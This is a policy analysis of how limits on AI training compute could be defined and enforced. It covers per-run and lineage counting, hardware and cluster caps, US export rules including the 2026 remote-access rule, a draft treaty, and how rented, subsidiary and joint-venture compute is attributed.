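If governments limited every training run to 10^24 FLOP, the example developer's yearly total of about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP would be enough for 1,260 runs at the limit, or 126,000 runs of 10^22 FLOP. The company would do many of them side by side, and in the table it divides its fleet so that each run takes 2.9 days.

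| Size of each run | Chips per run | Runs at one time | Runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 10,000 | 10 | 1,260 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1,000 | 100 | 12,600 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 100 | 1,000 | 126,000 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1 | 100,000 | 12.6 million |

These numbers are upper bounds. If the company used half the fleet to serve customers and achieved 20% utilisation instead of 40% on the rest, it could do 315 runs at the limit or 31,500 runs of 10^22. In either case, the per-run limit doesn't affect total computation, so a limit of 10^23 would rule out the largest experiments but leave the company with just as much computation for the others. An aggregate limit that halved its computation would halve every number in the last column.

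A per-run limit even makes one part of research easier. Without a limit, the company might train a model with 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy its whole fleet for 29 days. It could hardly repeat that run just to compare two methods, so it would have to rely on predictions from smaller runs. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it can repeat even its largest permitted run hundreds of times. It can test batch sizes, learning rates and new optimisers directly at full size, so errors in predicting from smaller runs matter much less for the models it is allowed to train.

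Those errors still matter for anything above the limit. If a technique helps only at 10^25 FLOP, no number of runs at 10^24 can confirm it, and researchers might discard it after poor results at small sizes. The count of 1,260 runs therefore doesn't show how many important discoveries need a larger run, though Barnett's catalogue of past advances helps to answer that. The speedruns are also a narrow sample of AI research. They cover pre-training of small models, where an experiment takes minutes and one number measures success. Post-training a model to reason or to work as an agent may require starting from a capable model, which researchers could train under the limit only if 10^24 FLOP were enough.

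## One large job done as several smaller ones

A developer does not have to start each run from scratch. It can load the parameters from an earlier run and carry on training, so ten runs of just under 10^24 FLOP might produce ten separate models or one much more capable one. A per-run limit therefore needs a rule for which computation to add together. The narrowest rule counts each run alone. Lineage counting adds up everything that went into a model:

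lineage compute = the sum of the FLOP of all the distinct jobs that contributed to the finished model

The word "contributed" is hard to define because an earlier job may supply parameters, outputs to train on, or only a lesson for the researchers, and a regulator has to decide which of these to include. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended including by default all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters, with a few specific exclusions. They warned that any definition gives developers a reason to design systems that comply only technically. They also thought it impractical to write a separate rule for every new technique.

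### Further training of an existing model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, then trains it further on new text in four more stages of the same size. Each stage is well under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a limit on single stages would allow all five. If the limit instead applies to the total compute used across all stages, the developer passes it during the fourth stage and reaches 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of the fifth.

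Each stage begins where the last one stopped, so the five together take about as much arithmetic as a single run of 1.5 × 10^24 operations. Developers usually make the adjustments to the model smaller towards the end of a run, and restarting after that may lose some efficiency, but pausing a run and resuming it loses almost nothing. The example developer's whole fleet could complete each stage in about two hours.

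Developers already build models in stages for ordinary reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3. Sanderson and colleagues report that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, an export version of the H100 with similar arithmetic speed. At 40% utilisation, that is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues put post-training at roughly 20% of R1's compute, which would make the later stage about 10^24 FLOP. Counting only that stage would leave out about four-fifths of R1's compute.

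The EU's threshold avoids this gap because it applies to "cumulative" computation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and any later development by or on behalf of the same company belongs to the same model, even after release. A company that carried out all five stages would have to report 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. California's count also covers later training and, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), any "other material modifications".

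A lineage total can only grow, which would be awkward for companies that update their models often. If a model started at 9 × 10^23 FLOP and its developer spent 10^22 FLOP a month on updates, it would reach a 10^24 limit in ten months. The developer would then have to stop updating it or start again from scratch. Erben and colleagues observe that frequent updates already make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one, and that continuous training makes it unclear what counts as a separate "training run".

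### Separately trained parts

A developer can also train several models and join them. It might average their parameters, or keep the models side by side in a larger one and train a small component to choose which of them handles each input. Joining them takes little computation. If four models took 4 × 10^23 FLOP each and the final run to join them took 10^22, counting only the final run would give 10^22 FLOP. A lineage count, which includes the four earlier runs, would give 1.61 × 10^24.

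The European Commission requires a company to count the compute that trained existing parameters when it merges or averages those parameters, or uses them as the starting point for a new model.

The parts of a divided job often start from the same base model, whose training compute a regulator should count only once. Suppose that a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, makes three copies, trains each on a different subject with another 10^23 FLOP, and then merges them. Each copy took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, including the base. Adding the three gives 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but that counts the base three times. The merged model took 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the limit.

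A model built by combining several smaller training runs is usually less capable than one trained in a single run with the same total compute. Averaging the models' weights tends to work only when they share a starting point, because independently trained networks organise what they learn differently. Keeping the models separate and using them together avoids that problem, but none of them has learned from the others' data. A lineage total, which adds up the compute of every run behind a model, may therefore overstate what a merged model can do, though for a cap this is safer than understating it.

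### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the parent. The student learns from the parent's answers or from the probabilities the parent assigns to each possible next word. More generally, any training material that a model generates is called synthetic data. The student benefits from the parent's training without receiving the parent's parameters, so a lineage rule that follows only parameters would not include the parent.

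Suppose that a parent with 100 billion parameters, trained with 10^25 FLOP, writes a trillion tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP for the whole text. The developer keeps the best tenth, adds other material and trains a student with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. There are then three possible totals for the student:

- its own run: 5 × 10^23 FLOP
- its own run and the writing of the data: 7 × 10^23 FLOP
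- both of these and the parent's training: 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission uses the second total for the systemic-risk threshold. A company must count the compute used to generate any synthetic data that is not public, including the nine-tenths it threw away, because it needed the whole batch to find the best tenth. It may leave out the parent's training and the generation of public synthetic data, which can be indistinguishable from other public text.

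Leaving out the parent model's compute makes sense in a reporting law, since a parent above 10^25 FLOP normally carries its own duties. The same exclusion would leave a large gap in a cap. If governments introduced a limit of 10^24 FLOP now, developers could still legally distill existing models of 10^25 FLOP or more. The guidelines also treat similar jobs differently, counting the training compute of four models when a developer merges their parameters but not when it trains one student on their outputs.

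Counting every parent model's compute in full would be too strict, because nobody could then lawfully train even a small, specialised model on the outputs of a leading one. The web also contains so much model-written text that almost any new language model would have an enormous compute total. A more practical rule might count a parent's compute only when the developer deliberately obtained its outputs for training, though the regulator would then have to establish where the data came from.

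Some methods produce their data during training. In self-play, for example, a model improves by playing games against itself. Erben and colleagues note that self-play relies heavily on the kind of computation developers use to serve models, and is now spreading from games to language models. A regulator that counted only the computation used to adjust the parameters would miss much of the computation in these methods.

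### One run at several sites

When a developer spreads a run over several data centres, each site typically trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the text and exchanges adjustments with the other sites. The copies stay almost the same, and the result is one model. If five sites each perform 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the training run uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, but a count at any one site would include only a fifth of that.

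A training run split across sites is easy to define, because the regulator can add up the compute used for each model, wherever the chips are. The European Commission's hardware formula already does this, because it does not include location.

Splitting a training run across locations is less efficient than splitting it over time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the size of the top open models' parameters at around one terabyte. Sending that much data over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, and a long run updates the parameters many thousands of times. The sites can exchange data less often, but their copies of the model then diverge, and the model may learn less from each operation. How much less depends on the method and the number of sites.

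Better methods would lower that cost, and Barnett lists them among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He worries that a developer could train a dangerous model across several clusters, each small enough to be exempt from monitoring. A lineage rule would still forbid the run, but the authorities might not know that the clusters were training the same model. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or, if that is not enough, lowering the size at which monitoring begins. Lowering it would make the rules more intrusive because they would apply to many more owners. The regime he describes would also restrict research that makes distributed training easier.

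### Developers who build on open models

Many companies publish their models' parameters for anyone to download and adapt, and a strict lineage rule would affect everyone who adapts them. Suppose a university takes an open model trained with 9.95 × 10^23 FLOP and fine-tunes it on medical texts with another 10^22, about 36 days' work for eight H100s. The total of 1.005 × 10^24 would break a 10^24 limit, although the university's own job was only a hundredth of that size. If the open model had been trained with 10^25 FLOP before the limit existed, any fine-tuning of it would be illegal.

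The EU spares most such developers a provider's legal duties through a one-third rule. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The European Commission tells companies that cannot find out or estimate the original figure to use a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. A company above it generally has to document only its own changes, but it takes on the full safety duties if the original model had systemic risk.

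This rule would not work well in a cap. Suppose five companies each carry out one of the five stages of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and each compares its own work with the model it received.

| Company | Lineage total after its stage | Its stage as a share of the model it received |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 × 10^23 | No earlier model |
| Second | 6 × 10^23 | 100% |
| Third | 9 × 10^23 | 50% |
| Fourth | 1.2 × 10^24 | 33.3% |
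| Fifth | 1.5 × 10^24 | 25% |

The fourth company takes the model past 10^24 FLOP, but it adds exactly a third of the compute already used to train the model, and the rule applies only above a third. Neither it nor the fifth company would become a provider. The amount a company can add without becoming a provider also grows with the compute used to train the original model. A company could add about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, which is more than three times the 10^24 limit.

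The European Commission chose a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it did not want to discourage work on small ones. A proportion is reasonable for deciding who must write the documentation, but a cap would need a fixed allowance, perhaps 10^22 FLOP, and would have to count successive companies' modifications together. Developers would also need to publish each model's running total so that the next company knew how much of the allowance remained.

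Erben and colleagues point out that post-training can greatly strengthen particular abilities with comparatively little compute, so even a small allowance could let some models above the limit become more capable. A regulator could limit these gains by lowering the allowance, but that would also restrict harmless fine-tuning.

California's law uses a revenue test to exempt small developers from most of its requirements, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, explains. Such a test suits a disclosure law, but in a compute cap it would let any small company that could obtain the chips train a model of any size.

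### Experiments that leave only a method behind

Lineage counting does not restrict ordinary research in small runs. Moonshot AI used Muon in Kimi K2 but did not build on the NanoGPT speedrun's tiny models, so their computation would add nothing to Kimi K2's lineage total. The example developer could likewise do 126,000 runs of 10^22 FLOP in a year. If each run trains a new model, each model has a lineage total of only 10^22 FLOP, and the developer can use everything it learns from them in a final model whose lineage is a single run.

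A regulator could try to close this gap by counting experiments toward the limit on each model that benefits from them. If final runs took a tenth of a developer's R&D computation, roughly their share of OpenAI's spending in 2024, a 10^24 FLOP limit that included experiments would leave only about 10^23 FLOP for the final run. But one experiment can inform a dozen models, including other companies' models if the researchers publish the result, and there is no sensible way to decide how much of the speedrun's computation to count toward Kimi K2. It would be simpler to limit all of a developer's computation, whichever model it is for.

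## Limits on the total compute an actor controls

A regulator that limits an actor's total computing power has to choose what to measure. It could count the chips the actor holds, the chips connected in any one cluster, the operations performed in a month or year, or the chips in a whole country. The American rules and the draft treaty described below all count hardware rather than operations.

### Four ways to set the limit

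A cap on compute holdings applies at all times. A cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents would require the example developer to give up half its compute, and it could protect its research only by serving fewer customers.

A cap per cluster is much weaker. A cluster is a group of chips connected fast enough to work together on one job. If no cluster could exceed 16 H100-equivalents, the example developer could divide all its chips into 6,250 clusters and still do about 126,000 runs of 10^22 FLOP a year, as many as under a per-run limit of 10^24 FLOP. Each run would take 18 days on 16 chips instead of 2.9 days on 100, so researchers who need one result before choosing the next experiment would progress more slowly.

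If the limit is a budget of operations, a monthly budget with no carryover discourages large runs more than a yearly budget with the same annual total. Under the yearly budget of 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP described earlier, the example developer could do a run of 10^26 FLOP at full speed. If the regulator instead granted a twelfth of that budget each month, the same run would use nearly two months' allowance. The developer would have to stop almost all serving and experiments in the meantime, or stretch the run over a longer period.

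A national quota limits a country's total compute, but not any one company's share of it. If one company held an entire quota of 50,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. Ten companies with equal shares would each need about 19 months. The country would have the same total compute for experiments either way, though the ten companies would probably repeat some of each other's work.

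### From a number of chips to the size of a run

At 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Sixteen perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so they would need about five years for a run of 10^24 FLOP. About 760 H100s perform nearly 10^25 FLOP a year, which is roughly the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Their combined total processing performance (TPP) is 12 million, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives as the licensing threshold in a new US rule on remote access to chips.

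A five-year run would make little sense while methods are improving. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the rate Barnett cites. A developer with 16 H100s could start now and finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in five years. Or it could wait four years and train for one. That run would use only 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but its methods would be 81 times as efficient. It would be equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods, sixteen times as much as the five-year run.

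This reasoning also gives a best length for a run on fixed hardware, if the developer has to finish by a certain date and can't change methods once the run has started. A run of L years performs computation in proportion to L, but each extra year means starting a year earlier, with methods a third as efficient. The best length is the one that maximizes L × 3^(−L), which is L = 1/ln 3, or about eleven months. At the slower rates of 1.6 to 1.7 times a year that METR cites, it is about two years. The largest sensible run on 16 H100s is therefore roughly between 2 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP, even if the law sets no limit on runs. The calculation assumes that methods keep improving, which would happen more slowly if the same cap applied to every laboratory.

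A hardware cap limits the size of training runs as well as their number. A limit on the size of single runs doesn't directly limit hardware, because a developer could buy ten times as many chips and do ten times as many runs. It might have less reason to buy them if it couldn't train larger models, but it could still use them to serve models and run experiments.

No single cap on chips can rule out very large runs while leaving small-scale research largely intact. To keep a year-long run below 10^24 FLOP through hardware alone, a regulator would have to limit each developer to about 79 H100-equivalents. The example developer could then do only about 100 runs of 10^22 FLOP a year, down from 126,000. A cap that let the developer keep most of its experiments, such as 50,000 H100-equivalents, would also let it complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two months.

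### Counting chips or counting speed

A cap on the number of chips loosens whenever faster chips replace older ones. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 V100s would take about 231 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, while 1,000 H100s would take 29 days and 1,000 GB200s about 12. If a government had capped companies at 1,000 chips when the V100 was the leading model, the same cap would now allow them twenty times as much computing power.

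Limiting the chips' total speed, measured in H100-equivalents or TPP, avoids this. A company replacing H100s with GB200s could have only two GB200s for every five H100s it gave up. It could still get more computing done within the limit by raising utilisation or buying chips with more memory for the same arithmetic speed. A fixed limit on total speed, like a fixed limit on training runs, would also become less restrictive as algorithms improved.

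### The cluster trigger of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set reporting thresholds for both training runs and hardware. Companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report the location and total power of any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, if its machines were in one data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second.

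That is the speed of 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, the example developer's whole fleet. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster needs 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, so the hardware threshold covered sites that could cross the run threshold within about a month. However, the order did not specify a precision, and at 8 bits about 50,000 H100s would have met the hardware threshold.

Both thresholds triggered reporting requirements but did not limit compute. The hardware threshold also applied to each site separately. If performance was counted at 16-bit precision, the example developer could have put 50,000 chips in each of two data centres without having to report either. President Trump revoked the order in 2025 (Caputo, 2025).

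### Quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The US government came closer to an aggregate limit in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and divided countries into three groups. Companies based in 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could expect refusal. Every other country received a quota.

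The quota was 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The government would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota and then refuse them. Chips that broke down or left the country no longer counted, so the quota limited the hardware in a country rather than its total purchases. A country could have its quota doubled if its government gave sufficient security assurances.

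The quota still did not cap a country's total compute, because it did not cover two kinds of recipient. A small recipient could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year under the exception described earlier. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes that these imports did not count towards the national limit. A recipient that used the full allowance in all three years would have held the equivalent of about 5,100 H100s.

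Companies that passed a security review received much larger allowances of their own. Each could hold 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in a country at the start of 2025, rising in steps to 5,064 million (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. Several such companies could operate in the same country, and their chips did not count toward its quota. In 2027, three of them could together have held 960,000 H100s in a country with a quota of 50,000.

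A third set of limits applied to companies from the United States and its close allies that wanted a single approval to build data centres around the world. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power within the allied group and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, the example developer could have placed up to 25,000 outside the allied group, with no more than 7,000 in any one country. Doubling its fleet would have doubled both numbers, so the limits restricted where it put its chips but not how many it had.

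These limits fit the rule's purpose of keeping the most advanced AI in the United States and trusted countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the companies' allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. By design, the allowances grew eightfold over the three years. A government that wanted to slow AI research everywhere would instead need a fixed or falling limit that also applied at home.

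The rule produced no evidence of how quotas work in practice. Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported objections from the European Commission and from chipmakers, which said the rule could push countries towards Chinese technology. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the department acknowledged that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department formally rescinded it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that the department did this in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access, and stated there that nobody had ever enforced the old rule.

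### The draft of March 2026

Between the announcement and the formal repeal, the Commerce Department considered a different system. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* cited a Bloomberg report on a draft that set tiers by the number of Nvidia GB300s, a fast chip from the generation after the H100. Exports of up to 1,000 would get a simplified review. Larger installations would need clearance before the exporter could apply for a licence, and might be subject to inspections. If one company wanted to operate 200,000 or more in one country, that country's government would have to negotiate with the US government and promise investment in American AI infrastructure.

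The draft combined several of the limits described above. Its top tier was based on the number of chips one company had in one country. The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reported that, for small installations to be exempt from licensing, recipients would have to accept software that stopped their chips from being joined into a larger cluster. This condition resembled a cap per cluster. None of the tiers set a fixed maximum, since a buyer that met the conditions could have as many chips as Washington would approve.

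Press accounts gave the tiers in numbers of GB300s. If the final rule had applied the same numbers to whatever chip was current, each tier would have covered more compute with every new chip generation. Converting the tiers to TPP would have prevented that. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it to the White House for review, so the question never came up in practice, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported that an official told Reuters the draft had never got beyond an early stage.

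### A threshold of 16 chips

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a far lower hardware threshold. It was written by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared site, where a new international agency would monitor it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and that individuals rarely own that many. The draft measures clusters by processing speed rather than number of chips, with 15,840 TPP equal to one H100-equivalent. Chips form a cluster if they share a location, have fast enough connections, or work together on a job, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by linking many small sites over slow connections.

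The draft limits the size of training runs but not how many chips anyone may hold in declared sites. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so developers could not use the full 10^24 to improve today's largest models. They would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and wait for approval, but could do smaller ones freely.

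The hardware threshold supports these limits by making secret violations slow. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could finish an unreported 10^22 FLOP run in 18 days and reach the post-training limit in about six months, but it would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. The head of the agency could change the thresholds immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council approved it.

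The draft would still allow the example developer a lot of research computation. With its whole fleet in declared sites, the developer could do more than 126,000 runs a year just below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. The agency might treat some groups of small runs as one, because the definition of a training run includes large searches over settings, but the draft does not explain how to add them up.

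Yudkowsky and Soares deal with that research separately. Under their draft treaty, the agency would classify work on better methods for frontier models as controlled or banned, however little compute it used. They evidently do not expect compute limits alone to stop algorithmic progress. The agency could also order an owner to switch off a group of chips if inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing. This power could turn its monitoring into a limit on total compute, but the agency would use it because verification had failed, not because the owner had reached a maximum.

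The table compares these hardware lines, assuming 40% utilisation. For the March 2026 draft, it counts a GB300 as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the value Epoch AI gives for the slightly older GB200.

| Hardware line | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: largest unmonitored cluster | 16 | 2 × 10^23 | 5 years | 500 years |
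| AI Diffusion Rule: small recipient, one year's imports | 1,700 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 17 days | 4.7 years |
| March 2026 draft: simplified review | 2,500 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| AI Diffusion Rule: national quota | 50,000 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 14 hours | 58 days |
| Executive order: reporting trigger for one site | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| AI Diffusion Rule: approved company in one country, 2027 | 320,000 | 4 × 10^27 | 2 hours | 9 days |
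| March 2026 draft: talks between governments | 500,000 | 6.3 × 10^27 | 1.4 hours | 6 days |

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

A government can also measure a developer by what it spends. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large AI companies rather than to particular models. They suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A law could instead count only spending on compute. Either test would trigger duties, which the paper leaves open, but would not cap spending or compute.

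The case for limiting total compute rests partly on the fact that a model's training compute is hard to measure. Runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and a regulator must decide whether to count the lost work. Small models can also be very capable. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

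In one of their examples, which concerns automated research, a company uses a model above the threshold to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold. A regulator that wanted to include the new model would have to decide how much of the discovery to attribute to the old one, and what to do when the new model finds a further improvement. A test based on the developer's spending avoids these decisions because the company is covered throughout, and the money it spends on experiments counts whether or not they lead to a released model.

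Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some dangers do not depend on any one model, such as a company failing to protect an important algorithmic discovery from theft. They expect spending thresholds to need revising less often than model thresholds, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology does.

Spending is a rough measure of research capacity. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumed when it estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, $1 billion would rent between 38,000 and 76,000 H100s for a year. A fixed spending limit would allow more computation as prices fall, much as a limit on the number of chips does as chips improve. A company could also make an important discovery while spending less than the limit. That matters more for a law meant to restrain algorithmic progress than for one meant to inform governments about the largest developers.

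To turn this approach into an aggregate limit, a government would have to replace the spending test with a cap on each developer's total compute. It would also have to decide which companies count as one developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the law might sometimes have to treat closely related companies as a group.

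## Whose compute counts: cloud rental, subsidiaries and partners

Suppose that of the 100,000 H100-equivalents the example developer uses, it owns 20,000, rents 60,000 from cloud companies, and gets the other 20,000 from a joint venture that owns them and in which it holds a 40% stake. To check compliance with an aggregate limit, a government needs an attribution rule, which specifies whose total each chip or hour of computation counts towards. The table applies four possible rules to this fleet.

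| Attribution rule | Own chips | Rented chips | Venture's chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership: chips the company itself owns | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Ownership share: its own chips plus 40% of the venture's | 20,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 28,000 |
| Majority control: its own chips plus all those of any company it owns more than half of | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Use: every chip that does its work | 20,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

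If the cap is 50,000 chips, the company is at twice the limit when the government counts by use, but well within it under the other three rules, which would also let it rent any number of additional chips. Ownership is easier to establish than use, because it appears in purchase records and company registers. But an experiment gives the same result on a rented chip as on an owned one, so a limit meant to slow research has to count use.

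Counting chips by majority control also makes a developer's total jump suddenly. If the developer raised its stake in the venture from 40% to 51%, its total would go from 20,000 to 40,000, even though it would have no more chips to use. If chips were counted by ownership share, its total would rise only to 30,200. Under the majority-control rule, a company could stay under the cap by setting up ten ventures with 50,000 chips each and holding 40% of every one. It could then use half a million chips that did not count towards its total.

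### Charging each chip once

A regulator might count each chip against both its owner and its user. The developer would then be assigned 100,000 chips, the cloud companies 60,000 and the venture 20,000, for a total of 180,000 when only 100,000 exist. A country with a national quota of 150,000 would appear to exceed it while using only two-thirds of it. A cloud company that owned 60,000 chips would also exceed a per-company cap of 50,000, even if it did no AI research and each of its customers rented only a few hundred.

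A simpler rule would count each chip towards its user while someone rents it and towards its owner the rest of the time, which brings the total back to 100,000. Counting by ownership share also avoids double counting, provided the venture has no total of its own, because the developer's 8,000 chips and its partners' 12,000 add up to the venture's 20,000. Counting by majority control can miss chips altogether. If two other partners hold 30% each, no partner has a majority, so the venture's chips count towards none of them.

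Counting by use is harder when rentals are short. If the cap of 50,000 chips applied to a company's average over a year, it would amount to a budget of 438 million chip-hours. The developer could use 600,000 chips for one month and none for the other eleven, and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days. A cap that applied at every moment would prevent this, but it would also make it illegal for a company to use 60,000 chips for a single afternoon.

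### Developers that rent

Leading developers differ in how much of their compute they own. Google trains its Gemini models on chips in its own data centres, while OpenAI built its GPT models largely on Microsoft's. Epoch AI's figure of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is based on use, so it includes rented chips that a count by ownership would leave out.

Estimates are more detailed for Chinese developers, which US export controls prevent from freely buying the most advanced chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. In April it had put the share at more than a third, but it has since built a new model of Chinese compute, so the lower figure doesn't show that rental declined.

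The rented share is higher for the compute that can train the most advanced models, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk put that share at about a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, but warned that its numbers were illustrative. It also cited an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

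Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk's count of Epoch's data. The company DayOne runs the two largest and earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Most of the rest is at a site in Batam, Indonesia, run by the American company Oracle. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials expressed concern.

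One company can own a data centre, another can own the chips in it, and a third can use them. Bridge Data Centres, which runs the third Johor site, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. If Megaspeed had rented the chips to a Chinese developer, a rule based on ownership would have counted them as Megaspeed's compute, while a rule based on use would have counted them as the developer's. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

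Some Chinese companies would rather own overseas compute than rent it. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to import 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled China's overseas compute. The US government returned the applications without acting on them.

### A US rule based on use

The US government has gone further than most towards counting by use, though only for companies from certain countries. Since November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to export advanced chips for any company if it, or the company at the top of its ownership chain, is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement covers these companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced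 Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The rules on renting chips were less clear. BIS had once advised that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. According to National Law Review (2026), a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the chips therefore seemed free to rent time on them in a neighbouring country.

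BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and in force since 19 November, was meant to close this gap. A new section of the export regulations, 15 CFR 744.24, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, the restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). The threshold depends on how much compute the restricted companies can use, whoever owns the chips.

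The rule is a licence requirement for companies from certain countries, not a general cap on compute. The threshold does not apply to a French company renting chips for its own business. Chinese companies have no fixed maximum either, because BIS reviews applications case by case and may license any amount. The rule is interim, and public comments are open until 19 January 2027. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 3 December 2026) describes the same threshold and exemption as the November text.

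BIS also stated in the rule that the 2023 requirement had always covered some rentals. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now reads it as applying when a restricted company buys the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. The two tests can give different results, as three hypothetical data centres show.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | 2023 control: more than half | 2026 control: more than 12 million TPP |
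|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | No licence needed | Licence needed |

A test based on a share of the data centre becomes weaker as data centres grow, so it would make a poor compute limit. A fixed amount of TPP avoids this.

BIS advised companies to report themselves if they had broken the older requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) called BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questioned whether BIS had the legal authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had supported a bill in Congress that would have given it power over remote access, but the bill has not become law.

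### Which companies belong together

A company could get around any cap by splitting into several smaller companies, each with its own allowance. The ultimate-parent test deals with the simplest version of this. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s through a subsidiary in Malaysia and 400 through another in Singapore, a regulator can count all 800 as the parent's.

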